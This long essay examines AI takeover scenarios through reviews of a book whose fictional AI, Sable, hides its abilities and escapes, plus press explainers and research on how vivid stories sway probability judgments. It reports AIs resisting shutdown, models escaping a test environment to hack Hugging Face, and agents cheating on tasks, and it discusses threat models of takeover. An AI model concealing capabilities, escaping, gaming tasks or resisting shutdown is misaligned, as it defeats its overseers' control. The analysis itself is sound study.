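Alexander thought the book was impressive and would recommend it to ordinary people as an introduction, but he disliked the story. He called it "unnecessarily dramatic sci-fi" and preferred *AI 2027*, which he helped write. His main objection was to parallel scaling. He knew of nothing like it, and it seemed to be there only to turn a gradual story with many competing AIs into one where a single AI suddenly becomes dangerous. He argued that Yudkowsky and Soares should defend such a technique at length if they think it is likely, because it is where they differ from more moderate people, and he couldn't see why they had included it if they don't.

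The general idea isn't so far-fetched, since many existing models already do better when they use more computing power on a task. The size of Sable's gain in one night is more of a stretch. A company would normally measure the improvement from a technique like this on a few chips first, and so have some idea of what to expect from 200,000.

Alexander also complained about the twists, because each one gives readers another chance to decide that the story is crazy. Sable has only sixteen hours, then has to smuggle itself out, and the plot goes on to include stolen cryptocurrency, AI boyfriends and a virus. He thought Yudkowsky and Soares were still arguing with people who said twenty years ago that nobody would let an AI near the internet or a factory. Companies now allow both without hesitation. But *AI 2027* could be calmer partly because its characters hand over power willingly. Yudkowsky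 and Soares wanted an AI that wins against people who are trying to be careful, so theirs has to do more.

Ball disliked nearly everything about the book, calling it a blend of "third-rate sci-fi", poor technical analysis and worse geopolitics. He compared the parables that open its chapters to a school play about road safety, and noticed that their sceptics tend to scoff at a wiser character shortly before dying horribly. His more serious complaint was that the book explains how easily a very advanced AI could kill us but skips over how anyone would get to such an AI and why safeguards would fail. The book does show Galvanic's safeguards failing, but only in the Sable story, whose events are invented.

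Transformer's *Book Review* was more positive about the book's general answer to how AI would kill us, and said that the comparison to the Aztecs facing guns explained well why nobody can predict the method. But the reviewer found the prose smug and thought its "fantasy-novel flourishes" did not make the authors seem competent, which matters when they are asking for drastic laws. The reviewer also wanted a better explanation of why an AI with different goals would kill us, given that humans still keep monkeys around. A commenter replied that more than half of primate species are endangered as a side effect of human activity.

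Collier takes the danger seriously and thought parts of the story sounded plausible. She objected that both the story and the wider argument depend on a sudden jump from AI that is weaker than humans to AI that is far stronger, which she says gets only two sentences in the introduction. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that humanity gets only one attempt at controlling a superintelligence, but if AI improves gradually, people can study each system and learn from their mistakes before the next one. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of her review that his arguments don't depend on a sudden jump. His third alternative opening describes a gradual path, though it ends with a threshold that nobody sees coming.

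In *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the reviewer for the magazine The Argument finds this part of the book the most convincing. They write that it "never seemed implausible" that a superintelligence could defeat us, perhaps because they are a parent. A five-year-old with superglue on their hands and a pool of it on the floor can't understand how a parent worked out who took it. Children who plan to lock a parent in a room and eat ice cream don't know enough to see why the plan will fail. The reviewer thinks human plans for containing a superintelligence are much the same.

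This comparison involves no weapons, and most listeners have been on at least one side of it. But it has the same weakness as the chess analogy. Parents start out in control of the house, the money and the car keys, whereas an AI would have to take them from us.

The Argument's reviewer also says that Yudkowsky and Soares give little argument for their claim that nobody could build a superintelligence that just answers questions honestly and has no long-term goals of its own. The reviewer says they assume, too, that waiting for more warning signs makes no sense. The reviewer thinks their weakest claim is that a company might stumble into superintelligence overnight.

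Taking nanotechnology out of the main plot didn't stop Alexander or Ball from calling the story science fiction, and only one of them is unsympathetic to the authors. Alexander, Collier and The Argument's reviewer all thought the story didn't adequately explain the sudden appearance of an AI much more capable than anything before it, a problem that changing the weapon couldn't have fixed. Five professional writers are a small and unusual sample, and three of them already knew the arguments well. But their agreement suggests that this premise needs more support, and that a less dramatic story wouldn't have satisfied them.

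### The video and the Riemann hypothesis

AI in Context, a video channel run by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, retold the story in a 40-minute video that also had to cover the book's main arguments. In its version, Sable reasons in words, has no long-term memory, and runs as many separate copies instead of one mind spread over 200,000 chips. The video also leaves out the later waves of the pandemic. AI in Context says it made these changes to keep the story simple and to make Sable look more like a bigger version of today's models. The team wanted to show that the danger might not require any major new invention, and did not mean the changes as a criticism of the book.

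The video therefore drops parallel scaling, the technique Alexander had objected to most. A story with fewer assumptions is more likely to be true, and viewers can compare this Sable with chatbots they have used. But parallel scaling explained why Sable suddenly became so capable. Without it, viewers have to believe that ordinary progress could produce such an AI before anyone noticed the danger.

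80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, a page that accompanies the video, lists sources on how realistic the story is, including experiments in which AIs resisted being shut down and a case where a model seemed to realise it was being tested. The page also links to several critiques of the book. The experiments support individual steps of the story, but they don't show how likely it is that all of the steps would happen together in a system capable enough for them to matter.

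The video left out one detail from the book that is now dated. Sable solves a few of Galvanic's problems but hides that it could also prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, because a proof "would earn Sable more attention than it wants". On November 20, 2026, fourteen months after the book came out, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Alpöge guided the approach until Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as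 correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

In 2025 a reader could reasonably have taken Sable's mathematical ability as a sign that the story was set in a distant or imaginary future. That ability is now a poor reason to dismiss the story, much as AlphaFold removed an old objection to Yudkowsky's email example. But we can't tell from Claude's proof whether an AI would escape or design a new disease. The most worrying thing about Sable in this scene is that it conceals what it can do, whereas Claude produced its proof openly, working with a mathematician. The episode doesn't rule out concealment in general, since nobody outside would know if another AI had found a proof first and kept quiet about it, but it is one real example of an AI that had this ability and didn't hide it.

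## September 2026, when the press asked how exactly AI would kill everyone

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years helping to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, he expected superhuman systems that could hack anything, transform any field overnight and gain real power and resources. Readers had to guess how the systems would use these abilities to kill people.

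Evan Hubinger publicly replied that Coxon was right, and gave a personal estimate that the chance was above 10% within ten years. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Alignment means getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend. The next day Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". But Axios reports that four weeks earlier Hinton had told CNN that anybody who gives such a probability is making "a wild guess", and that his own guess was 10–20%.

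Other researchers had already resigned with similar warnings, but far fewer people noticed. Fortune (2026) notes that when Hinton left Google in May 2023, there was no public backlash against AI for his warning to build on. By September 2026, most Americans opposed new data centres. OpenAI had also revealed in July that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, suggests that this gave the public a concrete example of an AI going rogue. Neither explanation involves a better takeover scenario, and Coxon didn't offer one.

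He soon noticed the gap himself. He wrote on X that he needed to work on explaining exactly how AI would end humanity, and that "it is very difficult to convey specific scenarios". He didn't say whether he had a sound scenario in mind and couldn't explain it, or whether no particular scenario holds up well when spelled out.

### What the explainers chose

Reporters tried to supply the missing explanation. Axios published its explainer the day after the resignation. The Wall Street Journal followed a day later with an article that Hindustan Times also ran, as *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*. CNN's explainer appeared on Scripps News, and the Associated Press wrote one that ran in the Los Angeles Times. Toby Walsh, an AI professor in Sydney, listed five scenarios in a commentary for CNA.

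| Explainer | Mechanisms, in order | Whose views it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Axios | Weapons made with AI's help, attacks on infrastructure, AI that improves itself | AI researchers and executives |
| Hindustan Times (The Wall Street Journal) | Engineered viruses, cyberattacks, nuclear war, paper clips | AI company staff and an investor |
| Scripps News (CNN) | Disease, robots, nuclear weapons | Two people who expect disaster and three sceptics |
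| CNA (Walsh) | A method we can't foresee, paper clips, bioweapons, nuclear war, other humans | Walsh himself |
| Los Angeles Times (Associated Press) | Nuclear winter, bioweapons, runaway AI, takeover of the internet | A cybersecurity researcher, RAND's study |

All five include biological weapons, and four include nuclear war. None mentions nanotechnology, which was Yudkowsky's main example for a long time. Nate Soares came closest when he told CNN that an AI might make its own life forms in an automated laboratory. He also said the real worry was an AI that could "start from almost nothing" and end up with weapons more advanced than nuclear ones. This is much the same idea as Yudkowsky's email story, but it leaves out the diamond and the chemistry.

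Three of the explainers instead describe the paper clip maximiser, a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Someone tells a superintelligence to make as many paper clips as possible, and it turns the whole Earth into paper clips, people included. The example explains why an AI with no ill will might destroy us, but not how. Turning cities and mountains into paper clips would take something like Drexler's assemblers, a technology as extravagant as nanobots. Because the example doesn't name the technology, a reader who doubts it has nothing to look up.

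The explainers also disagree about basic facts. CNN says nuclear weapons are generally understood to be capable of killing all human life. Walsh thinks present stockpiles might kill half of humanity, mostly through famine, and RAND's team also expected survivors. Walsh and Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, draw opposite lessons from Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's nuclear plant. Walsh cites it as a reason to doubt that keeping weapons off the internet makes them safe. Khlaaf told CNN that somebody had to carry the worm in on a USB drive, which limits what an AI could do by itself. Both describe the worm accurately, but they differ on how easily an AI could find a person to carry the drive.

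Some items on the lists don't explain how AI would kill everyone. The Associated Press ends with a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a swarm of AI agents might soon take over the internet and cause billions of dollars in damage, but adds that such attacks might not end humanity. Mother Jones' *How the author of a bestselling book on biological war feels* (2026) runs through several scenarios and singles out biological weapons as more than "merely theoretical". Its evidence is that Anthropic caught scientists trying to get round Claude's safeguards, which suggests that people might misuse AI.

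Walsh says his list runs from vague to precise and, roughly, from least to most probable. The first item is that a superintelligence would kill us in a way we can no more imagine than a family dog can imagine thermonuclear war. If that means "by some means or other", it includes the third item, a superintelligent bioweapon, and so can't be less likely. Walsh's order makes sense only if he means a method nobody has thought of.

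Walsh's last and supposedly most precise scenario is that AI destroys jobs, spreads misinformation and replaces friendships until society breaks down. This may well be the easiest scenario to believe, but Walsh says very little about how everyone would then die. Isolated communities would be just as hard to kill as in RAND's pandemic scenario, and here nobody is trying to kill them. The list was meant to calm people down, but The Free Press Journal's *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?* presented it in a headline as the "five most likely scenarios".

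CNN asked the widest range of people, including Eric Xing, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon who also has a doctorate in microbiology, and Herbert Lin of Stanford, who works on nuclear risk. The Associated Press quotes only one outside critic, a cybersecurity researcher, on scenarios that range from viruses to nuclear winter. All five explainers mention biological weapons, but none quotes an infectious disease specialist on whether a pandemic could kill everyone.

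### Soares and the answer that details don't matter

CNN reports that Soares and others who expect disaster consider the details irrelevant. They argue that once an AI can improve itself without human help, it will find methods that people can't imagine.

The usual support for this answer is the comparison with chess, and chess ratings make the comparison exact. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the stronger player can expect this share of the available points:

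1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

With a gap of 800 points, that is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.01), or about 99%. The formula doesn't use any information about openings or tactics, so a person who has never learned the rules can still use it to predict who will win. If the weaker player asks how exactly they will lose and then finds a good reply to the move somebody suggests, the prediction stays at 99%. Soares is right that declining to name a method isn't necessarily an evasion.

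But the formula assumes that both players start with the same pieces. A player with only a king can't checkmate anyone, however skilled they are, so skill stops being enough somewhere between a full set and a lone king. An AI that starts from almost nothing is close to the lone king. Soares most needs an argument for that case, and the chess analogy can't provide one.

He could answer that a king and one pawn can be enough to win, because a pawn that crosses the board becomes a queen. An escaped AI might likewise start with a little stolen money or a few rented servers and use them to get more, as Sable does. The reply is fair, but it brings the argument back to details, such as whether anyone would notice the AI while it was still weak and what it could buy or build before they did.

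How much skill matters also depends on the game. In noughts and crosses, a careful child can draw with any opponent, and more skill wouldn't change that. Breaking into computers is probably more like chess, where more skill helps. Making a new virus is somewhere in between, since a cleverer designer would choose better experiments but would still have to wait for the results. A superintelligence could choose to compete only where its skill counts most, which supports Soares's case. Its opponents, unlike chess players, might also not know they were competing.

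Walsh's comparison to a dog is weaker than it looks. A dog can't imagine a nuclear weapon, which is possible, or a perpetual motion machine, which isn't. So our failure to imagine a way for AI to kill everyone is a poor reason to believe either that we are safe or that such a way exists.

Soares told CNN about automated laboratories and about robots that build more robots until people can no longer switch the AI off. CNN answered that Elon Musk's company has repeatedly missed its own dates for selling a humanoid robot. If the details don't matter, as Soares reasons, that objection hardly weakens his argument, but believers can't count the robots as support for it either.

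### Falsifiability, evidence for laws, and "sci-fi"

Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told CNN that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation would count against them, or else they resemble religious arguments. The objection is serious here because believers can call an AI's misbehavior a warning sign and say that a well-behaved AI is biding its time. Refuting one way an AI might kill everyone also leaves all the others. CNN contrasted this with Musk's promise to put people on Mars, where anyone can at least ask whether he has a vehicle that would get there.

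Hubinger's estimate is nearly impossible to check by waiting. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10% and another puts it at 0.1%. If everyone is still alive in 2036, the first had given that outcome a 90% chance and the second 99.9%:

0.90 ÷ 0.999 ≈ 0.90

Ten years of survival would therefore reduce the odds in favour of the first forecaster by only about a tenth. If humanity did not survive, nobody would be left to compare the forecasts.

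The best reply is that people often have to estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened, and engineers do this by testing the parts. Some parts of the AI argument are testable too, including whether training gives AIs goals that nobody intended, whether AIs deceive the people who monitor them, and how much they speed up AI research. *AI 2027* made several such predictions, and its authors published their mistakes. But the part that matters most is the superintelligence itself, and nobody can test one yet. Khlaaf's objection therefore counts heavily against confident forecasts, including the forecast that a superintelligence could never kill everyone, and much less against taking the danger seriously.

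Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, gave an unhelpful answer when CNN asked whether he doubted that the present path leads to superintelligence. "It's going to happen," he said, unless people deliberately stop it.

Xing objected to the biology first. He compared making a virus to building a Lego model without instructions, where the order, the temperature and the surroundings all have to be right and one misplaced piece ruins it. If it were easy, he said, drug design would be easy too. He added that plans for chemical weapons are already on the internet, but laws and controls on supplies stop most people from using them. Larsen answered that scientists already ask AIs which experiments to run, so a much smarter AI could trick one of them into building a virus and releasing it. That might get round the controls, since a working scientist can order supplies legally, but it doesn't make the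 virus any easier to design.

Xing then called the appeal to an unfathomable superintelligence "handwaving", which he thought was fine in a conversation or a debate, but he said laws need a chain of physical evidence and measurable consequences. His standard seems reasonable for a ban on superintelligence, which would sacrifice a lot if the danger turned out to be imaginary. It seems too strict for less drastic measures. The Kill Switch Act, a bill from one Democrat and one Republican in the House of Representatives, would require the largest AI companies to be able to disable their systems quickly. A legislator can support that without knowing whether a rogue AI would use viruses or drones. But the AI that Soares fears would probably prevent anyone from using the switch, so the laws that are easiest to justify without explaining how AI would kill people may be the least useful against a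 superintelligence.

The bluntest critic was Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity company SentinelOne and a member of OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council. He told the Associated Press that the arguments don't hold water, and called them "sci-fi" that appeals to a childish style of thinking and helps the AI companies recruit certain people. The Associated Press doesn't report which step of the argument he thinks fails.

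OpenAI and Anthropic both began with a mission to avoid catastrophe, and The Wall Street Journal notes that they attracted many employees who shared it. Coxon reports that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone, but some of that agreement comes from who applied for the jobs.

Coxon could answer the cruder charge that he was advertising. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) reports that he left two months before he would have received his shares, and he said he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. This is good evidence that he was sincere, but it has no bearing on whether he was right.

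In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball similarly argues that reporters assumed the people who make the technology must know best, and hardly asked where the claims came from. Knowing how to train a language model doesn't make somebody an expert on disease or nuclear war, so his criticism is fair for much of the coverage. It is less fair to CNN, which put the claims to three sceptics and gave them at least as much space as the believers.

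Other journalists had a different complaint about Coxon's vagueness. The technology writer Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting" and wanted proof of specific negligence, and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said he had revealed nothing that wasn't already public. They wanted evidence about how two companies behave, which might have led to an investigation but wouldn't have explained how an AI could kill eight billion people.

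### Whether people believed it

Surveys in the following weeks found widespread worry. Public First, a research company, polled 2,064 American adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, a total of 63%. In the same poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted it to continue. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

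It is harder to tell how much of this came from Coxon. In a Reuters poll that ended on 20 September, 69% said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The share who thought AI was bad for society rose from 36% in August to 39%, but with 1,277 people in the September sample, that change could easily be chance. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, hardly different from March. Many of these people were apparently worried about AI before anyone asked them to imagine human extinction.

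YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives stayed at about 45%. Both groups could read the same scenarios, so the quality of the scenarios can't fully explain who is worried.

Quinnipiac also asked which danger worried people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports the same order in a survey by CBS News and YouGov. Many people who told pollsters that AI might threaten human survival may therefore have been thinking of terrorists or governments rather than the misaligned AI that Coxon and Hubinger were warning about. The explainers could have encouraged this by mixing the two dangers, though misuse is also easier to picture.

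In *Will AI Kill Us All?*, a columnist for The American Conservative describes being half persuaded. The columnist is sceptical of new warnings after hiding under a school desk from Soviet missiles and later hearing that climate change would kill everyone. But when the columnist asked an AI how it could plausibly cause human extinction, a few of its ideas seemed "scarily plausible". In one, somebody tells a superintelligence to do whatever it takes to end war, and it seizes biological laboratories and ends humanity. The columnist was still "not convinced (yet)". This is only one reader, but here a mechanism did seem to make the danger more believable, even though it was no better supported than those in the newspapers.

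Politicians reacted quickly but did little. *How AI Could Kill Us All* (Klare, 2026) reports that on 14 September Senator Bernie Sanders told a conference in Washington that "you hit the brakes" when racing towards a cliff, and that President Trump called talk of AI's dangers a "hoax" the same day. The House of Representatives was in recess until November. The proposals included a pause on data centres, but many people already opposed these centres for their noise and energy use, so support for the pause is weak evidence that people believe AI could cause human extinction.

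### Real incidents in place of imagined weapons

In later interviews, Coxon clarified the timing but barely explained the mechanism. He told CNN that current models pose no risk of extinction, because the worst they could do is hack into something and damage infrastructure. He fears a system that improves itself faster than people can supervise it. He told The Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027.

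Others began with what AIs had already done. In The Nation, Klare promises to map the pathways to extinction, and opens with recent headlines and the Hugging Face attack. He then writes as though it were settled that a superintelligence would pursue its own interests and owe its makers no loyalty. The attack is too weak as evidence to settle that. OpenAI had been testing how well the two models could carry out cyberattacks, so hacking was part of their task, although breaking out and attacking another company was not.

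In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written for their book's anniversary, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) also listed real incidents from that year, including some in which swarms of OpenAI's agents worked together to cheat on tasks and gain access to the internet. A year earlier, Yudkowsky and Soares had needed an invented AI, Sable, to illustrate this behavior. The incidents make Sable's escape much easier to believe, but they don't make its virus any more plausible.

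The most thorough later attempt came from Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training chatbots and was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency until 2026. In three public lectures, published in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he explained how a takeover could unfold and what advantages AIs might have in hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons. He thinks the odds of a takeover would be roughly even if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could.

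Christiano compares the Hugging Face attack to a takeover attempt, step by step. The agents gained control of the computers running their own test, and he thinks this followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. The main differences were that the agents didn't treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. Listeners can check the account of the attack against published investigations, which they couldn't do with the diamondoid bacteria scenario. But agents with those motives would still have needed to get from controlling a cluster of computers to controlling a country, and Christiano, like everyone before him, can only forecast how that would happen.

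## Experiments on vivid and detailed stories

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, report an experiment on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would suspend relations. The second event can't be more likely than the first, because an invasion is only one of the things that might come before a suspension. But the forecasters rated it more than three times as likely. Tversky and Kahneman got the same pattern with other events:

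| Outcome alone | Average estimate | Outcome with a cause added | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of US–Soviet relations | 0.14% | Invasion of Poland and suspension of relations | 0.47% |
| A flood somewhere in North America drowns over 1,000 people | 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns over 1,000 people | 3.1% |
| US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically and US consumption falls by 30% | 0.36% |

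Tversky and Kahneman think this mistake, the conjunction fallacy, happens because people find it natural to ask how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred. An invasion of Poland would quite probably have led to a diplomatic crisis, and that impression raises people's estimate of the probability of the whole story, even though the invasion itself was unlikely.

The two groups' answers contradict each other, but that doesn't tell us which answer was wrong. The invasion story may have led one group to overestimate the risk, or the other group may have overlooked an obvious way for relations to collapse. The same problem arises with takeover scenarios. Suppose a listener gives human extinction by AI a 0.5% chance and then, after hearing a story about a virus, gives that story 2%. A sceptic will think the story misled the listener, while a believer will think the listener had failed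 to consider viruses. We can only find out who is right by examining the virus story itself.

In another experiment, 171 students read about a secretive businessman under police investigation and ranked possible police conclusions by likelihood. Half of them saw the conclusion that he had killed an employee, and 23% of that group ranked it above his being a drug addict. The other half saw the conclusion that he had killed an employee to stop him from talking to the police, and 50% ranked that above drug addiction. Tversky and Kahneman found that adding a motive or cause tends to make an event seem more likely if it explains the event well, seems fairly likely by itself and isn't obvious. Details that clash with each other have much less of this effect. People correctly judged that a man was less likely to be both bored by music and a hobby jazz player than to be either one.

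An engineered virus probably meets all three conditions for most listeners. Diamondoid bacteria would explain the deaths and aren't obvious, but few people think they're likely. So a nanotechnology story may not raise listeners' estimates the way the invasion of Poland did, and it may lower the estimate of someone who finds it absurd.

### Wording, counting and lists of routes

Part of the effect could be a misunderstanding, since someone who sees both statements might take "suspension" to mean suspension without an invasion. Yudkowsky responds to this objection in *Conjunction Fallacy*, a 2007 post on the forum LessWrong, by pointing out that each group of forecasters saw only one statement. Yudkowsky, who had published his own email story the year before, also asks readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to a prediction.

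Tversky and Kahneman also tried a version with bets, which didn't mention probability. They asked 260 students to choose a sequence of die rolls to bet on, with a prize of $25 if it came up. About half the students played for real money, and 65% of these chose a sequence that was the same as another on the list but with one roll added, so it was certain to be less likely.

Asking people to count helps much more. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave a higher figure for the second group. Only 25% made this mistake when asked how many men out of 100, and 11% when they also estimated the number of men over 55 first. Psychologists disagree about why this works. Counting may make it easier to see that one group contains the other, or "how many" may be less ambiguous than "how probable".

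A speaker could use the same method by asking listeners to imagine 100 futures in which somebody builds a superintelligence, then to estimate how many end with everyone dying and in how many of those a virus is the cause. Listeners can then see that the second number can't exceed the first, and that in any other futures where everyone dies, something else must kill them.

Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination, show that something is feasible and help to set bounds. Yudkowsky's lower-bound example is meant to do the last two. But they warned that using scenarios as the main way to judge a probability could be "highly misleading". Besides the conjunction fallacy, they warned that people judge an outcome reached through a chain of likely steps to be more probable than an equally likely one that could come about in many unlikely ways. This bias would help a story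 with one plot, such as the Sable story. It would work against Soares's argument that humanity could fail in many different ways, which listeners may give too little weight.

People usually judge an event more likely after reading a list of its possible causes, according to earlier studies summarised in *The Unlikelihood Effect* (Karmarkar and Kupor, 2022). Karmarkar and Kupor found that adding a number to each cause can reverse this. They told 390 people that everyone had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. Some then read that one kind of flea spread the infection, some read a list of seven kinds, and some read the same list with each kind's share of the risk, such as 8%. People who saw the separate shares judged the infection less likely, although all three groups had read the same total.

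In further experiments, adding even a single unlikely cause was enough to lower people's estimates, and it could do so even when it raised the total risk. Karmarkar and Kupor suggest that people come closer to averaging the figures than to adding them.

So a speaker who lists twenty ways for an AI to win, without giving probabilities, may make the danger seem greater than the list justifies. If the speaker adds that each has a 3% chance of working, the audience may think of 3% instead of 46%, which is the chance that at least one would work if all twenty were independent.

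### Events that are easy or hard to picture

People may also judge an event more likely just because they have imagined it. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 American election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Students who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than students who imagined Ford winning did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Imagining a good season made them more likely to predict that the team would play in a major bowl game, but didn't change their predictions of its win-loss record.

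Carroll also asked some students to explain how the event would come about, but explaining it had no effect beyond that of imagining it. If takeover scenarios work similarly, a vivid description of the ending could persuade people about as well as a careful explanation of how it would happen, which is a reason to be suspicious of vivid descriptions. But everyone in Carroll's study already knew how a candidate wins an election. An explanation might matter more when the listener can't see how the event could happen.

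Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, tested whether an event seems less likely when it is hard to imagine. They told students about an illness that was supposedly spreading on campus. Some students were given symptoms that were easy to picture, such as headaches and muscle aches, while others were given harder ones, such as an inflamed liver and a malfunctioning nervous system. Compared with students who had only read about the symptoms, those who imagined having the easy ones thought they were more likely to catch the disease, and those who tried to imagine the difficult ones thought they were less likely to.

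This result might mean that pandemics make better examples than nanotechnology. Most people can remember a pandemic, but a machine too small to see, working in the bloodstream, is hard to picture, much like the inflamed liver. If the finding applies here, asking a doubtful listener to picture diamondoid bacteria could be less persuasive than giving no example. Carlsmith, who accepted the argument but couldn't picture the nanobots, may have had this problem.

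But the comparison isn't exact. Sherman and colleagues varied the symptoms, which are effects of the disease, whereas in Yudkowsky's story the cause is hard to picture and the effect, everyone falling over dead in the same second, is easy. How hard something is to picture is also a poor guide to whether it's true, since people do get inflamed livers.

A similar effect appears when people have to think of examples. Someone who struggles to list eight things they do that raise their risk of heart disease may conclude that the risk isn't very high. A speaker who asks an audience to think of ways an AI could kill them might want to ask for only two, because people who struggle to think of more may feel reassured.

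The effect of imagining an event is stronger for some events than for others. In two later experiments by post, with 334 and 328 participants, researchers asked people to imagine and explain getting heart disease or cutting down on fat. The method worked better for the change in diet than for heart disease, which is closer to a takeover scenario because it is an unpleasant event that people would rather not expect.

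### Immersion in a story

Melanie Green and Timothy Brock proposed in 2000 that stories persuade people partly by absorbing them, which they called narrative transportation. A transported reader concentrates on the story, pictures its events and feels something about its characters, which leaves less attention for arguing with it. In one of their experiments, students read about a psychiatric patient who murders a little girl in a shopping centre. The more absorbed they were, the more their beliefs about the world fitted the story. In another, absorbed readers marked fewer passages as false or unconvincing. Tom van Laer and colleagues pooled many later studies in 2014 and also found that more absorbed readers were more persuaded.

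Green and Brock generally found that labelling a story as fact or fiction made no difference. A disclaimer like the one in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which says its story is not a prediction, may therefore do little to protect an absorbed reader. The finding also counts somewhat against the idea that people reject takeover scenarios simply because they resemble fiction, since people do absorb beliefs from fiction. But the students in these experiments were forming beliefs about ordinary subjects, such as how dangerous shopping centres are, and didn't have to accept that a new kind of machine was possible.

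Transportation may also help explain titotal's "gullibility filters", because a chemist who stops at a mistake is no longer absorbed in the story and may start looking for more.

Balanced information can divide opinion, as Dan Kahan and colleagues found in a 2009 experiment on about 1,850 Americans, most of whom knew little or nothing about nanotechnology. Without information about it, people with different cultural values had similar views. After reading a short, balanced account of its risks and benefits, people who favoured individual freedom and respect for authority became more positive, and people who favoured equality and community became more worried.

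The experiment suggests that explaining nanotechnology better might divide an audience rather than persuade it, although it wasn't about AI or self-copying machines. Something similar may already be happening with the idea that AI could cause human extinction. The gap between liberals and conservatives has grown in YouGov's polls, but this could have many other causes, including who was in government.

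### Tests of messages about AI

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the common complaint that talk of AI killing everyone draws attention away from the harm it already does, such as biased decisions and misinformation. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants from the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines and opening passages about either AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, except for a control group, which read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the results.

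The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the effect was 0.31 points, which was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. They found no consistent evidence that the headlines made people worry less about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read the headlines thought present harms would have somewhat less impact, but the larger third experiment did not repeat this result.

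The headlines had a modest effect, but they didn't persuade people that extinction was the main problem. People rated present harms as more likely than catastrophes whichever headlines they saw. The experiments compared extinction headlines with headlines on other subjects or with no headlines, so a speaker can't use them to choose between extinction stories.

In *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the finding but objected to Hoes calling extinction worries "sci-fi doom" when she announced it. He thought the phrase made the result more credible, because any bias she had would have favoured the opposite conclusion.

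*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) studied which messages might get Americans to act on their worries by signing a petition or contacting a politician. In October 2025, 1,063 people answered 15 questions each. For each question, they saw four messages drawn at random from a set of 18 and picked the most and least compelling. This format made them choose between messages, whereas a rating scale would have let them rate every message as important.

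Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, though Trippenbach and colleagues think worries about world security probably helped. This is the study's closest comparison of a familiar weapon with extinction in general. But the weapons messages may have made people think of terrorists, and none of the six themes was nanotechnology.

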